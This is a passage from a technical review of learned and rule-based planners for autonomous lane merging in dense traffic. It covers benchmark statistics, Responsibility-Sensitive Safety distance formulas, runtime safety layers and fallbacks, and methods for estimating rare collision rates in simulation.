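Some of the success rates are also inconsistent with 100 runs. Rates of 90.5 and 85.5 per cent are impossible with 100 runs but possible with 200. The simple planners' rates include 28.43 per cent, which would fit 29 successes in 102 runs, and 30.61 per cent, which would fit 30 in 98. Perhaps the researchers discarded some runs or ran different numbers for different methods. The discrepancy is too small to affect the large differences in success rate, but it matters for the small ones.

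The simple planners were weak baselines. They considered only one target point at each step and could not compare several gaps or speeds, so the result does not separate the effect of ignoring other drivers' reactions from the effect of a crude search. The policy also had an advantage because the test drivers followed the same rules as the drivers it had trained with.

### How much 100 runs can tell

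If a method succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, its true success rate is probably near 80 per cent, but another 100 runs would give a slightly different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that, over many repeated experiments, produces a range containing the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. Wilson's formula works well for success rates:

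[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 100, the interval is

(0.819 ± 0.081)/1.038

or about 71 to 87 per cent. For 81 successes in 100 runs, it is 72 to 87 per cent. The policy's 80 per cent and SGAN+MPC's 81 per cent among aggressive drivers are therefore indistinguishable, even before allowing for the easier rule. SGAN+MPC's true rate could be 12 points higher than the policy's or 10 points lower.

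The simple planners trail the policy by far more than chance would explain. Their best result, 36 per cent, has an interval of about 27 to 46 per cent with 100 runs, while the policy's 90 per cent in the same traffic has an interval that starts at 83. SGAN+MPC's leads of 10 and 13.5 points among mixed and cooperative drivers are also larger than chance would normally produce, so they come from either better planning or the easier rule.

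Saxena and colleagues conclude that the mix of drivers does not affect their policy's performance. In stop-and-go traffic, the policy succeeded in 87 per cent of runs with mixed drivers and 80 per cent with aggressive ones. With 100 runs each, the data are too few to support the conclusion, because the difference is consistent with no effect but also with a true drop of 17 points.

### Rules, learning and hybrids on interPlan

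More recent planners have been compared on a shared benchmark called interPlan. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark by editing recorded scenes from nuPlan. It has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight kinds. Five kinds involve construction sites, accidents, jaywalkers or parked vehicles. The other three require lane changes in light, medium or dense traffic, sometimes several in a row.

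"Dense" has a different meaning in this simulator, which places cars at random with spacings of up to 33 metres, so a planner can often find an existing opening. In each set of ten scenes, three have drivers who brake as soon as the ego-vehicle enters their lane, three have drivers who react only once it has fully merged, and four have a mixture. Negotiating with drivers who react late is hard, but a planner may not have to if it can find a long enough gap.

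The scoring also hides failures to merge. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision or stands still for too long. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of progress, comfort, speed, safety margins and the share of required lane changes completed. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that won the nuPlan challenge in 2023, compares 15 trajectories along its current lane and cannot change lanes. It scored 62 out of 100 in the dense lane-change scenes without ever reaching the goal lane, but would have scored zero on the benchmark of Saxena and colleagues.

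Any result near 62 may therefore mean only that the car kept yielding to other traffic and missed its turn. The table's figures for all 30 lane-change scenes are averages across the three densities, except SPDM's, which comes from a separate test of those scenes.

| Planner | Type | All 80 scenes | 30 lane-change scenes | 10 dense lane-change scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 62 | 62 |
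| IDM+MOBIL | Rules | 31 | 54 | 70 |
| SPDM | Rules | 64 | 84 | – |
| RAD | Rules | 72 | – | – |
| PlanTF | Learned | 33 | 54 | 73 |
| LAD | Learned | 40 | – | – |
| *TerraZero* policy | Learned | 71 | – | – |
| HybridLLMPlanner | Hybrid | 53 | 70 | 80 |
| SAH-Drive | Hybrid | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| RAD-LAD | Hybrid | 74 | – | – |

*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows why the total score is a poor guide to merging. It combines PDM-Closed with a generative network that proposes bolder trajectories, and a rule chooses between the two. The total rose from 42 to 64, but nearly all of the gain came from construction sites (18 to 72), accidents (0 to 44) and overtaking (9 to 78). In dense lane changes, SAH-Drive scored 63, one point more than a planner that never changes lanes.

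HybridLLMPlanner has the highest dense-traffic score in the table, 80. In this planner, a language model chooses a manoeuvre such as "merge left" once a second and PDM-Closed carries it out. Hallgarten and colleagues report that this version reached the goal lane in only 43 per cent of the lane-change scenes and avoided collisions in 87 per cent. It scored 48 in medium traffic. Denser traffic is unlikely to be easier, so the difference probably comes from individual scenes. With ten scenes, a single crash can take up to 10 points off the score.

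The highest total scores are from 2026. In March, *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) presented three planners. RAD is rule-based, and LAD is a small language model that selects a trajectory from a fixed set. RAD-LAD adds LAD's choice to RAD's candidates and uses rules to pick the best. RAD scored 72, LAD 40 and RAD-LAD 74, which suggests that the rules account for most of the hybrid's performance. The two-point gain from adding the language model is equivalent to fewer than two of the 80 scenes.

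The policy in *TerraZero*, published in July, is the most similar to the merging policy, since it learned by proximal policy optimisation without human demonstrations. It scored 70.87 on the 80 scenes and 71.31 on a larger set of 335. The paper ranks it ahead of every earlier planner, with SPDM second at 63.66, but its table of earlier results omits SAH-Drive, as well as RAD and RAD-LAD, which had already scored higher. The policy still scored well above the other fully learned planners in the paper's comparison, the best of which scored 42.1 on the 80 scenes.

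The policy that scored 42.1 was also trained with proximal policy optimisation, so the choice of algorithm does little to determine the score. Its reward covered only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the study that introduced it, says that it tends to overfit to the opponents it trained with. The *TerraZero* policy was trained among procedurally generated construction sites, crashed cars, jaywalkers and rule-based drivers, all of which resemble interPlan's test scenarios. Hallgarten and colleagues had intended interPlan to test how planners trained only on ordinary driving handle unfamiliar situations. Training on similar scenes is a sensible way to build a good driver, but it makes the *TerraZero* policy's score weaker evidence of how it would handle situations that nobody anticipated.

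On the larger set, the policy scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 67.1 for progress along the route, so it lost more points on progress than on collisions. There are no separate figures for dense lane changes, so it is unclear whether the policy was failing to merge.

### How far better rules can go

PDM-Closed was the standard rule-based opponent for several years, and learned planners may have beaten it because it could not change lanes. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* with SPDM, a planner that keeps PDM-Closed's constant-speed forecasts and scoring method but adds candidate trajectories into other lanes on the route. SPDM scored 42 on interPlan with 15 candidates, 59 with 30, and 64 with 60. Giving PDM-Closed 60 candidates in its own lane raised its score by only a point, so the improvement came from the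 lane changes.

The same study replaced the forecasts of several interaction-aware planners with perfect ones. None scored higher on interPlan as a result, and DTPP's score fell from 37 to 25, so forecast quality was evidently not what limited these planners.

Ghosh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with RAD. RAD searches for a new route at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, rewards getting closer to the goal, and relaxes some driving rules when the road is blocked. It also uses a set of typical trajectories taken from human driving, so its rules are not entirely hand-written. The rise from 42 to 72 supports their argument that many scenes were hard only because PDM-Closed lacked basic abilities.

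This argument starts to weaken when other drivers are reactive. In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested planners on the 30 lane-change scenes, first with the usual traffic, based on the Intelligent Driver Model, and then with drivers controlled by SMART, a network trained on human traffic. They also tested their own planner, BIBeR, which repeatedly adjusts its plan and its forecasts to each other, and relies less on this adjustment when other drivers behave unexpectedly.

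| Planner | Rule-based drivers | Learned drivers |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes | 61.6 | 54.1 |
| SPDM, with constant-speed forecasts | 84.1 | 63.4 |
| BIBeR, which models reactions | 81.2 | 70.0 |

The planners' ranking depended on how the simulated drivers were modelled. With rule-based drivers, SPDM beat BIBeR without modelling other drivers' reactions, and a version of BIBeR that also used constant-speed forecasts to filter its candidates scored only half a point more than SPDM. With learned drivers, BIBeR led by almost 7 points, and SPDM's advantage over a planner that never changes lanes fell from 23 points to 9. A likely reason is that the rule-based drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model and mostly hold a steady speed, which suits SPDM's constant-speed forecasts.

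*nuPlan-R* (2025) found the same weakness on a modified version of nuPlan, where rule-based planners scored lower when learned drivers replaced the rule-based drivers. The weakness also affects learned planners. In the tests with SMART, the imitation-trained PlanTF fell from 55 to 38, a larger drop than PDM-Closed's.

Better rules have therefore closed much of the performance gap in traffic with usable openings, particularly when the other drivers also follow simple rules. This has not been shown for a lane where every gap is shorter than the car. There, a constant-speed forecast rules out the extra candidates too, unless the planner shortens its collision check. A stronger rule-based planner would probably score higher than the 18 to 36 per cent achieved by the simple planners that Saxena and colleagues tested, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

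### A fair comparison

A test that could settle the question needs the gaps of the first benchmark and the stronger planners of the second.

| Part of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Traffic | Gaps of 0.5 to 3 metres, plus a control condition with 8-metre gaps |
| Drivers | The types used in training, and at least two types that no method has met |
| Methods | The policy, a rule-based planner with many lane-change candidates, an interaction-aware planner, and a car that never changes lanes |
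| Inputs and computing | The same sensor information, control limits and time per decision |
| Tuning | The same effort for every method, on scenes kept out of the final test |
| Success | The same rule for all, such as 5 seconds in the target lane before the same time limit |
| Failures | Separate counts for at-fault collisions, being struck by another car, leaving the road, reaching the dead end and running out of time |
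| Merge time | The share of runs merged after 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds, with failures included |

The control condition identifies broken planners. If a planner cannot enter an 8-metre gap, its failure in tighter traffic is not evidence about interaction. The car that never changes lanes shows what a method can score without merging.

The unfamiliar drivers should differ in how they yield as well as in speed. One type could come from a network trained on human traffic, and another could close gaps on purpose. Researchers should report results for each type separately, since an average could hide a sharp drop in success among drivers who refuse to make room. They should also record how hard other drivers had to brake, because a method can raise its success rate by forcing its way in.

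A time limit on decisions matters because a simulator, unlike real traffic, can pause while a slow planner computes. Fan and colleagues report that SAH-Drive takes up to about a second to make some decisions, in a simulation that advances in 0.1-second steps.

Separate failure counts are useful even when two planners have similar overall scores, because the planners may need different fixes. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) ran eight planners in the CARLA simulator under the same rules. Two of them had almost the same driving score, 30.4 and 29.8. The first completed 69 per cent of its routes on average, while the second completed 55 per cent but committed fewer infractions.

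The number of runs depends on the smallest difference that matters. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, each method needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. Telling 80 per cent from 90 takes about 200 runs per method, and telling 80 from 85 takes about 900. Telling 80 from 81, the difference between the policy and SGAN+MPC among aggressive drivers, would take almost 25,000. These numbers apply to each type of driver separately, and proving that crashes are very rare takes many more.

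Starting every method from the same scenes usually reduces the number of test runs needed, because scenes that are easy or hard for all methods no longer add to the measured difference between them. The researchers should also train the policy several times with different random seeds, because extra test runs make one trained network's score more precise but don't show whether other training runs would produce similar scores.

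## Restricting the policy's actions at run time

The network of Saxena and colleagues controlled the simulated car directly, with no check on its actions. They write that they execute the policy "blindly", so they cannot guarantee that it avoids collisions, or even that the car will stay still when every action is dangerous. They suggest adding an overseer that decides whether each action is safe to carry out, or having the policy only set targets for a conventional controller, which can handle explicit constraints.

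Either remedy would add a safety layer, a separate component that checks, changes or blocks the policy's actions while the car is driving. Such a layer would normally enforce distances longer than the gaps in dense traffic. In the policy's successful merges, the closest distance to another car averaged 0.3 to 0.4 metres, so a layer that required several metres would have blocked most of them.

### A formula for safe following distance

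In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that obeys RSS should never cause a collision, although another driver may still hit it. The rules formalise five pieces of common sense: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that nobody has given you, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

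For two cars driving in the same direction, the shortest safe distance between them is

vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car has speed vᵣ and the front car v_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate B, while the rear car accelerates at a for a response time ρ and only then brakes, at a rate of at least b.

Suppose both cars travel at 3 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates b and B of 4 and 8. These values are only illustrative. The distance is

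1.5 + 0.25 + 2 − 0.56 = 3.2 metres

A 4-metre car that needs this distance both ahead and behind can enter only gaps of at least 10.4 metres, almost four times the 2.7 metres in the earlier example. If the driver behind takes a second to respond, as people typically do, the distance needed behind rises to 6.6 metres and the gap to 13.8 metres. Slower traffic makes the rule easier to satisfy. At 1 metre per second, with the original response time, the car needs 1.2 metres at each end and a gap of 6.4 metres.

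The ego-vehicle would break the rule before it tried to merge, because a gap of 2.7 metres is too small for following another car at 3 metres per second. A layer that enforced the rule would make the ego-vehicle drop back or slow to about 2.6 metres per second in its own lane.

The safety proof works by induction. It starts from a safe distance and shows that if the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car's response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again. If a car cuts in half a metre ahead of another, the distance is unsafe from the start, so the proof doesn't apply. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to prove that the rule for following another car prevents collisions. That proof covers motion along the lane, but a merge also depends on motion across it.

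### How the rule treats a gap that is opening

RSS defines a situation as dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The ego-vehicle may therefore drive right beside the left lane before the gap opens, as long as it keeps enough sideways distance from the cars in that lane.

The minimum sideways distance is calculated similarly. Suppose each car might accelerate towards the other at 0.2 metres per second squared for half a second, then brake its sideways motion at 0.8 metres per second squared, and that 10 centimetres must remain between them when both have stopped moving sideways. An ego-vehicle drifting left at half a metre per second must then start to respond when its side is 63 centimetres from its neighbour's. In lanes 3.5 metres wide, the sides start 1.7 metres apart. The simulated drivers of Saxena and colleagues notice the ego-vehicle once it has moved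 over by 70 centimetres to a metre, when the cars are still at least 70 centimetres apart. With these values, the rule allows the policy to probe and blocks only the entry.

If the follower responds by slowing to 2 metres per second over one second, as in the earlier example, the wait depends on the distances the layer enforces.

| Distance required in the target lane | Gap needed | Time after the follower starts braking | Road used at 3 m/s |
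|---|---|---|---|
| Half a metre at each end | 5 m | 2.8 s | 8 m |
| RSS with more lenient assumptions | 6 m | 3.8 s | 11 m |
| RSS with the values above | 9 m | 6.8 s | 20 m |

The last row needs 9 metres instead of 10.4 because a follower at 2 metres per second requires only 1.8 metres. RSS therefore accounts for a driver who is already slowing, but the merge still uses 20 metres of road, and the dead end may be only 5 metres away.

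The follower may also stop widening the gap before it is large enough. At 3 metres per second, the Intelligent Driver Model driver described earlier settles 2.7 metres behind the ego-vehicle's rear bumper, half a metre less than RSS requires. The layer would then block the merge even though the driver had yielded. One solution is to merge more slowly, because at 1 metre per second the same driver leaves 1.5 metres, which satisfies RSS.

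Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not intend the rule to block traffic, and they call it over-cautious to accept only gaps that a car could enter without anyone else reacting. They argue that a car without priority should be able to merge at a junction as long as the car with priority can stop in time, and they expect this to be crucial in dense traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and points out that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the rule's numerical values.

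The lenient row assumes that the ego-vehicle reacts in 0.2 seconds and the follower in one second, that neither accelerates before braking, and that every car brakes at exactly 4 metres per second squared. The ego-vehicle then needs a gap of 0.6 metres ahead and 1.4 metres behind. But if the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the ego-vehicle hits it at about 2 metres per second. A layer can therefore allow more merges only under stronger assumptions about other drivers.

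### Leaving dangerous actions out

A designer can also restrict the actions available to the policy, which researchers call shielding when a separate component removes the unsafe ones. In the level-k study by Bouton and colleagues, the policy chooses a desired speed of 0, 3 or 5 metres per second, and the Intelligent Driver Model converts this into an acceleration. The car therefore brakes for a car ahead whatever speed the policy picks. Bouton and colleagues describe this part of the design as safe but note that other drivers' unpredictable behaviour might still cause collisions.

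No safety rule restricted steering, because large gaps were rare in the traffic and requiring a minimum gap would have made the merge fail. The policy could still steer into a car beside it or cut in front of one that could not stop, and every learned policy collided in more than 2 per cent of runs.

The speed rule assumes that the car ahead gives enough warning before it slows. When the ego-vehicle is halfway between lanes, it has two cars ahead, and a controller that follows only one of them may drive into the other. Braking for either car also brings the car behind closer, and the rule does not account for this.

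### Checking everywhere another car could be

A stricter layer uses reachability analysis, also called set-based prediction, to compute every position that another car could occupy. It blocks any action that might put the ego-vehicle in one of those positions. This guarantees that the ego-vehicle won't collide with any driver who stays within the assumed limits, even if that driver doesn't yield.

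In the earlier example of the 2.7-metre gap, suppose both cars are travelling at 3 metres per second. If the front car may brake at 8 metres per second squared and the follower may accelerate at 2, their possible positions meet after 0.85 seconds. From then on, no part of the gap is certain to be free. The layer has to block the merge even if the follower is about to slow down, because the follower could also speed up.

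In *Learning Interaction-Aware Guidance for Trajectory Optimization in Dense Traffic Scenarios*, Brito, Agarwal and Alonso-Mora (2022) review several safety methods of this kind, including reachable sets and barrier functions, which keep a system out of a forbidden region. They conclude that these methods ignore interaction and are highly conservative in dense traffic. This conclusion comes from a literature review rather than a test, but the arithmetic supports it.

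The layer blocks fewer actions if it checks for an escape at each step instead of checking the whole merge in advance. The ego-vehicle may edge over as long as it could still return to its lane or stop safely afterwards. This permits probing, but the escape depends on the car behind in the original lane. Once the ego-vehicle is mostly out of that lane, the driver behind may move up into the space. If that driver accelerates harder than the check allows for, the ego-vehicle can be left between lanes with no verified way back.

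### Letting the policy set the speed

Brito and colleagues at Delft University of Technology took an approach similar to the second suggestion of Saxena and colleagues. Their policy observes the car in front and the car behind and outputs only a desired speed. A model predictive controller then chooses the acceleration and steering to follow a given path at about that speed, under constraints that keep the ego-vehicle on the road and clear of other cars. If the controller finds no solution, the ego-vehicle brakes.

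During training, Brito and colleagues switched the collision constraints off so that the policy would experience dangerous situations. When they trained a policy with the constraints on, its average reward rose faster for the first 12 million steps because the controller corrected its mistakes. After that, the policy trained without the constraints did better because it had learned to drive close to other cars.

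In *Safe Navigation in Dense Traffic Scenarios using Reinforcement Learning as Global Guidance*, Agarwal (2020) tested an earlier version on a ramp, with 400 runs for each type of traffic. The baselines were a learned policy that sent its speed choices directly to the car and the controller with a fixed desired speed of 3 metres per second. Each run ended in a merge, a collision or a timeout.

| Other drivers | Learned speed, no collision constraints | Controller with fixed speed | Learned speed and controller |
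|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative | 97% merged, 1.5% collided | 59% merged, 6% collided | 97.5% merged, none collided |
| Mixed | 80% merged, 2% collided | 38% merged, 30% collided | 81% merged, none collided |
| Mostly uncooperative | 20% merged, 5.75% collided | 9% merged, 54% collided | 35% merged, 0.25% collided |

The middle column shows that collision constraints do not guarantee that the car avoids collisions. The controller assumes that other cars hold their speed, and once a driver has closed in, there may be no solution that satisfies the constraints. It collided in more than half of its runs among uncooperative drivers. The same constraints worked far better with a policy that had learned when to approach or hang back. Brito and colleagues report that penalising the policy in training whenever the controller found no solution made such failures much rarer.

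Much of the combined system's safety therefore depends on the learned component, which comes with no guarantee. The system had one collision in 400 runs among uncooperative drivers and none in the other two rows, but even zero collisions in 400 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.75 per cent. In the team's later tests, it had no collisions in the main comparison but collided in 1 per cent of runs among mixed drivers who reacted only to where the ego-vehicle was, not to where it was heading. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that performance fell among drivers unlike those in training and that the problem could be worse in real traffic.

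The traffic may also have been looser than they describe. They write that no gap exceeded 2 metres, but they placed 5-metre cars 7 to 10 metres apart. If they measured between the cars' centres, the gaps were 2 to 5 metres long. Most merges would still have needed another driver to make room.

In one of their examples, the policy wrongly expects a driver to yield and starts to merge after 12 seconds. The driver keeps going, so the controller steers the car away, and the car merges in front of a more cooperative driver about 10 seconds later. The car still had room to retreat. Without that room, the controller would have had to brake with the car partway across.

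Constant-speed forecasts are the weak point, and Brito and colleagues propose replacing them with forecasts that account for interaction. Mustafa and colleagues use such forecasts in their planner. A safety layer that used them could approve a merge because the follower will probably slow down, but its guarantee would be only as reliable as that prediction.

### Limits imposed during training

Another approach is to restrict the policy while it learns and let it drive without a separate layer afterwards. In constrained reinforcement learning, the program receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

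expected discounted cost ≤ d

where d is a limit set by the designer. If a collision costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a limit of 0.01 allows about one collision in 100 runs, ignoring discounting. The policy could meet this limit by driving perfectly in 90 easy runs and crashing in a tenth of the 10 hard ones. The limit applies to the average, so it does not make any particular action safe.

*GIN* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on city routes in the CARLA simulator, among cars that ignored traffic lights. One of its baselines limits the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average. *GIN* adds a network that predicts the other cars' paths, and imposes a cost whenever a predicted path crosses the ego-vehicle's. The policy then receives a cost signal before a collision, which helps because collisions alone are too rare to learn from efficiently.

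| Method | Reached the destination | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 48% | 44% |
| Limit on the worst outcomes | 54% | 35% |
| *GIN* | 76% | 19% |

Most of the improvement in the last row probably came from the network, not the constraint. When Yoo and colleagues removed the constraint but kept the main parts of the network, the car still reached its destination in 71 per cent of runs. Adding the constraint raised this to 74 per cent, and adding the cost for crossing paths raised it to 76. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, although Yoo and colleagues do not give collision rates for this comparison.

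A collision rate of 19 per cent is far too high for street driving. The approach also assumes that real drivers behave like those in training. If a driver unexpectedly closes the gap when the ego-vehicle is halfway across, nothing overrides the network's output. Constrained training can still complement a safety layer, because the layer seldom has to intervene if the policy seldom chooses dangerous actions.

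### Switching between drivers

With arbitration, the vehicle has two or more complete driving controllers, and a separate component selects which one to use. A rule-based controller might handle ordinary traffic and hand over to the learned policy when the target lane has no usable gap. The survey by Shen and colleagues includes a 2020 system that switches between a simple feedback controller, a learned policy and a safety-oriented policy depending on how complex the surroundings are.

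The simplex architecture pairs a simple controller that engineers have verified with a more capable but less predictable one. The simple controller takes over whenever the car is about to leave the conditions in which that controller can keep it safe. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, cites this architecture and several safety layers based on the RSS rules.

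The guarantee assumes that the switch comes early enough for the rule-based controller to cope with whatever other drivers do next. That assumption is reasonable while the ego-vehicle is in its lane, where the controller only has to follow the car ahead. Halfway through a merge, however, the controller takes over a car that is at an angle to the road and partly in front of another vehicle. If its rules cover only lane keeping, it may steer back without checking whether the original lane is still free. Engineers therefore have to test the handover as well as testing the learned policy and the rule-based controller separately.

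The two drivers can also undo each other's actions. If the learned policy edges over and the arbiter rates this as too risky, the rule-based driver may return the car to the middle of the lane. Once the arbiter hands control back, the policy may edge over again. The follower's driver then sees a car that repeatedly starts to merge and gives up, and may become less willing to yield.

### Designs that companies describe

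Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe Mobileye's design, which combines learning with fixed rules. A learned function estimates the long-term value of manoeuvres such as following one car or overtaking another, with at most 10,000 trajectories to inspect at any time. RSS sets the safety requirements that the chosen manoeuvre must meet. In a 2017 proposal, Mobileye claims that the model guarantees the automated vehicle's planning will cause no accidents. This guarantee depends on other drivers staying within the assumed limits.

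Bouton and colleagues, whose level-k study was supported by the Honda Research Institute, expected that a future system in a real car would use a separate controller to trigger emergency braking.

Emergency braking protects well against hitting the car in front, but it is less suitable as the only fallback in a dense merge, because the most immediate danger may be the car behind.

### When the car is halfway across the line

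A safety layer that rejects an action has to replace it with another. A car in the middle of its lane can usually slow down and keep following the car ahead. But once its front corner is in the next lane, none of its three options is always safe.

| Fallback | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Abort and return | Free space in the original lane, and enough speed to steer back | Another car has moved up into the space |
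| Hold position | Drivers behind in both lanes who can stop | The follower hits the car, or it blocks both lanes |
| Complete the merge | Room ahead in the new lane, and a follower who is slowing | The follower keeps going |

Braking hard to a stop can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the ego-vehicle and the follower both travel at 3 metres per second, with 1 metre between them, and the ego-vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The follower hits it after 0.7 seconds, at a closing speed of 2.8 metres per second, before a typical driver has reacted. If the follower reacts after one second and then brakes equally hard, the ego-vehicle needs a gap of 3 metres behind it to stop safely. If the ego-vehicle instead brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the gap shrinks by only half a metre during that second. A layer that responds to every danger with full braking is therefore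 badly suited to this situation.

The ego-vehicle takes time to return to its lane because it has to steer. With the steering limits of Saxena and colleagues, at 3 metres per second and an angle of 10 degrees, it drifts about 30 centimetres further left before it starts to come back. If it was half a metre over the line, returning takes roughly 3 seconds and 9 metres of road. If it has stopped before aborting, it has to drive forwards again to return.

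Under RSS, if the follower fails to brake when it should, the ego-vehicle must take evasive action, provided it can do so without breaking the rules towards any other car. It chooses the manoeuvre on the assumption that the follower will keep its present acceleration. If the original lane is still free, the ego-vehicle can move back. If another car has filled the space and there is no room ahead, RSS may offer no permissible evasive manoeuvre. The rules can then be used to assign responsibility for the collision, but cannot prevent it.

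The layer should therefore restrict the policy mainly before the ego-vehicle crosses the line. It can let the policy edge over freely while the ego-vehicle can still return to its lane, then require evidence that the follower is slowing before letting it go further. Past the last point where the ego-vehicle can return, completing the merge is often safer than stopping, as long as there is room ahead. The engineer has to calculate this point from the ego-vehicle's speed, angle and steering limits, and from the position of the car behind it in the original lane.

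Once a fallback has begun, it should normally keep control until the car is fully in one lane. The policy of Saxena and colleagues has no memory, so if it regained control during a retreat, it might steer left again because the follower had slowed, just as another driver moved into the space.

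## Searching for rare collisions before road tests

A merging policy can complete 1,000 simulated merges without a collision and still be too dangerous for real roads, because it may cause a collision only once in tens of thousands of attempts. To find these rare collisions, an engineer can run far more tests or change the tests so that dangerous situations come up more often. The reliability of the results from either approach depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

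### The rule of three

Suppose that each merge ends in a collision with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n merges in a row without a collision is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, an engineer can rule out any p that would have given such a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

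p ≈ 3/n

A thousand merges without a collision are only enough evidence that the collision rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a car that made ten dense merges a day would crash about once a month. Showing that fewer than one merge in 100,000 ends in a collision takes about 300,000 merges without a collision, or about 474,000 if one occurs.

The rule assumes that the test merges are independent and representative of merges on the street. Ten runs that differ only in one car's starting speed therefore count as fewer than ten independent tests. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever engineers change the network.

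At Gigaflow's simulation speed, a small policy could drive 300,000 merges in under half an hour, assuming 20 seconds per merge and 60 other cars on the road. A complete driving system is much slower. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source system Autoware on a simulated town circuit, where about 3,500 laps took roughly 936 hours on several cloud servers.

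### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses disturbances, such as a change in another driver's acceleration or an error in a measured position. It looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), where s_t must be a collision

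Here s is the simulation state and a is the disturbance at each step. The search can treat the tested policy as a black box because it only has to reset the simulator, advance it, and check whether a collision has occurred.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used the method on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Adapted to merging, their procedure has five steps:

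1. The simulator sets up the dense lane, and the trained policy, which stays fixed, starts to drive.
2. At every step, the search program picks a disturbance for each nearby car.
3. The simulator advances, and the program receives a penalty that grows with how unusual the disturbance was.
4. A collision ends the run without further penalty. If time runs out first, the program receives a very large penalty, which increases with the ego-vehicle's distance from the other car.
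5. The program uses the total to choose better disturbances in the next run, by reinforcement learning or tree search.

The penalty in the third step determines which failures the search favors. If a driver's acceleration is normally distributed, the logarithm of its probability density falls by half the square of its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. One surge of 3 standard deviations lowers it by 4.5, while four smaller ones of 1 standard deviation lower it by 2 in total. A follower who creeps forward over four steps is therefore a more probable cause of a crash than one who surges once. The formula printed in Corso and colleagues' paper adds the distances without squaring them, which gives 3 and 4 and reverses the order. Finding the most probable failure requires the squared distances.

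The search also tends to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. Corso and colleagues countered this by adding a bonus for collisions whose trajectories differ from those already found. Even with this bonus, the method finds examples of failure but doesn't estimate how often collisions occur.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does estimate the rate. The engineer makes dangerous behaviour more common in the test, then corrects for this by weighting each collision. The weight is the probability of the run in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test, and

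estimated rate = sum of the weights of all runs that ended in a collision / number of runs

Suppose that in 1 of 1,000 ordinary merges, the follower starts to yield and then closes the gap. The engineer makes this happen in half of 2,000 test runs. A run with such a follower has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other run has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 40 of the 1,000 runs with a closing follower end in a collision and none of the others do, the estimate is

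40 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.00004

or 4 collisions per 100,000 merges. Ordinary testing would need about a million merges to produce 40 collisions and be as precise.

The saving applies only to the danger that the engineer made more common. The 1,000 other runs had no collisions, but by the rule of three, that is still consistent with a collision rate as high as 0.3 per cent, which is 75 times the estimate. A single collision among them would have made the estimate 26 times as large.

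The estimate is also proportional to the assumed probability that a follower closes the gap. If drivers on a real street do this in 1 of 100 merges, the true collision rate is about ten times higher than the estimate. If the driver model excludes this behaviour, the collisions it causes have a weight of zero and don't count towards the estimate.

### Training the surrounding cars to cause crashes

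With dozens of cars and hundreds of steps, nobody can choose by hand which actions to make more common. The weight of a run is also the product of one ratio per altered action, so altering many actions makes the weights vary enormously. To deal with this, Feng, Yan and colleagues altered only a few actions in natural traffic in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021).

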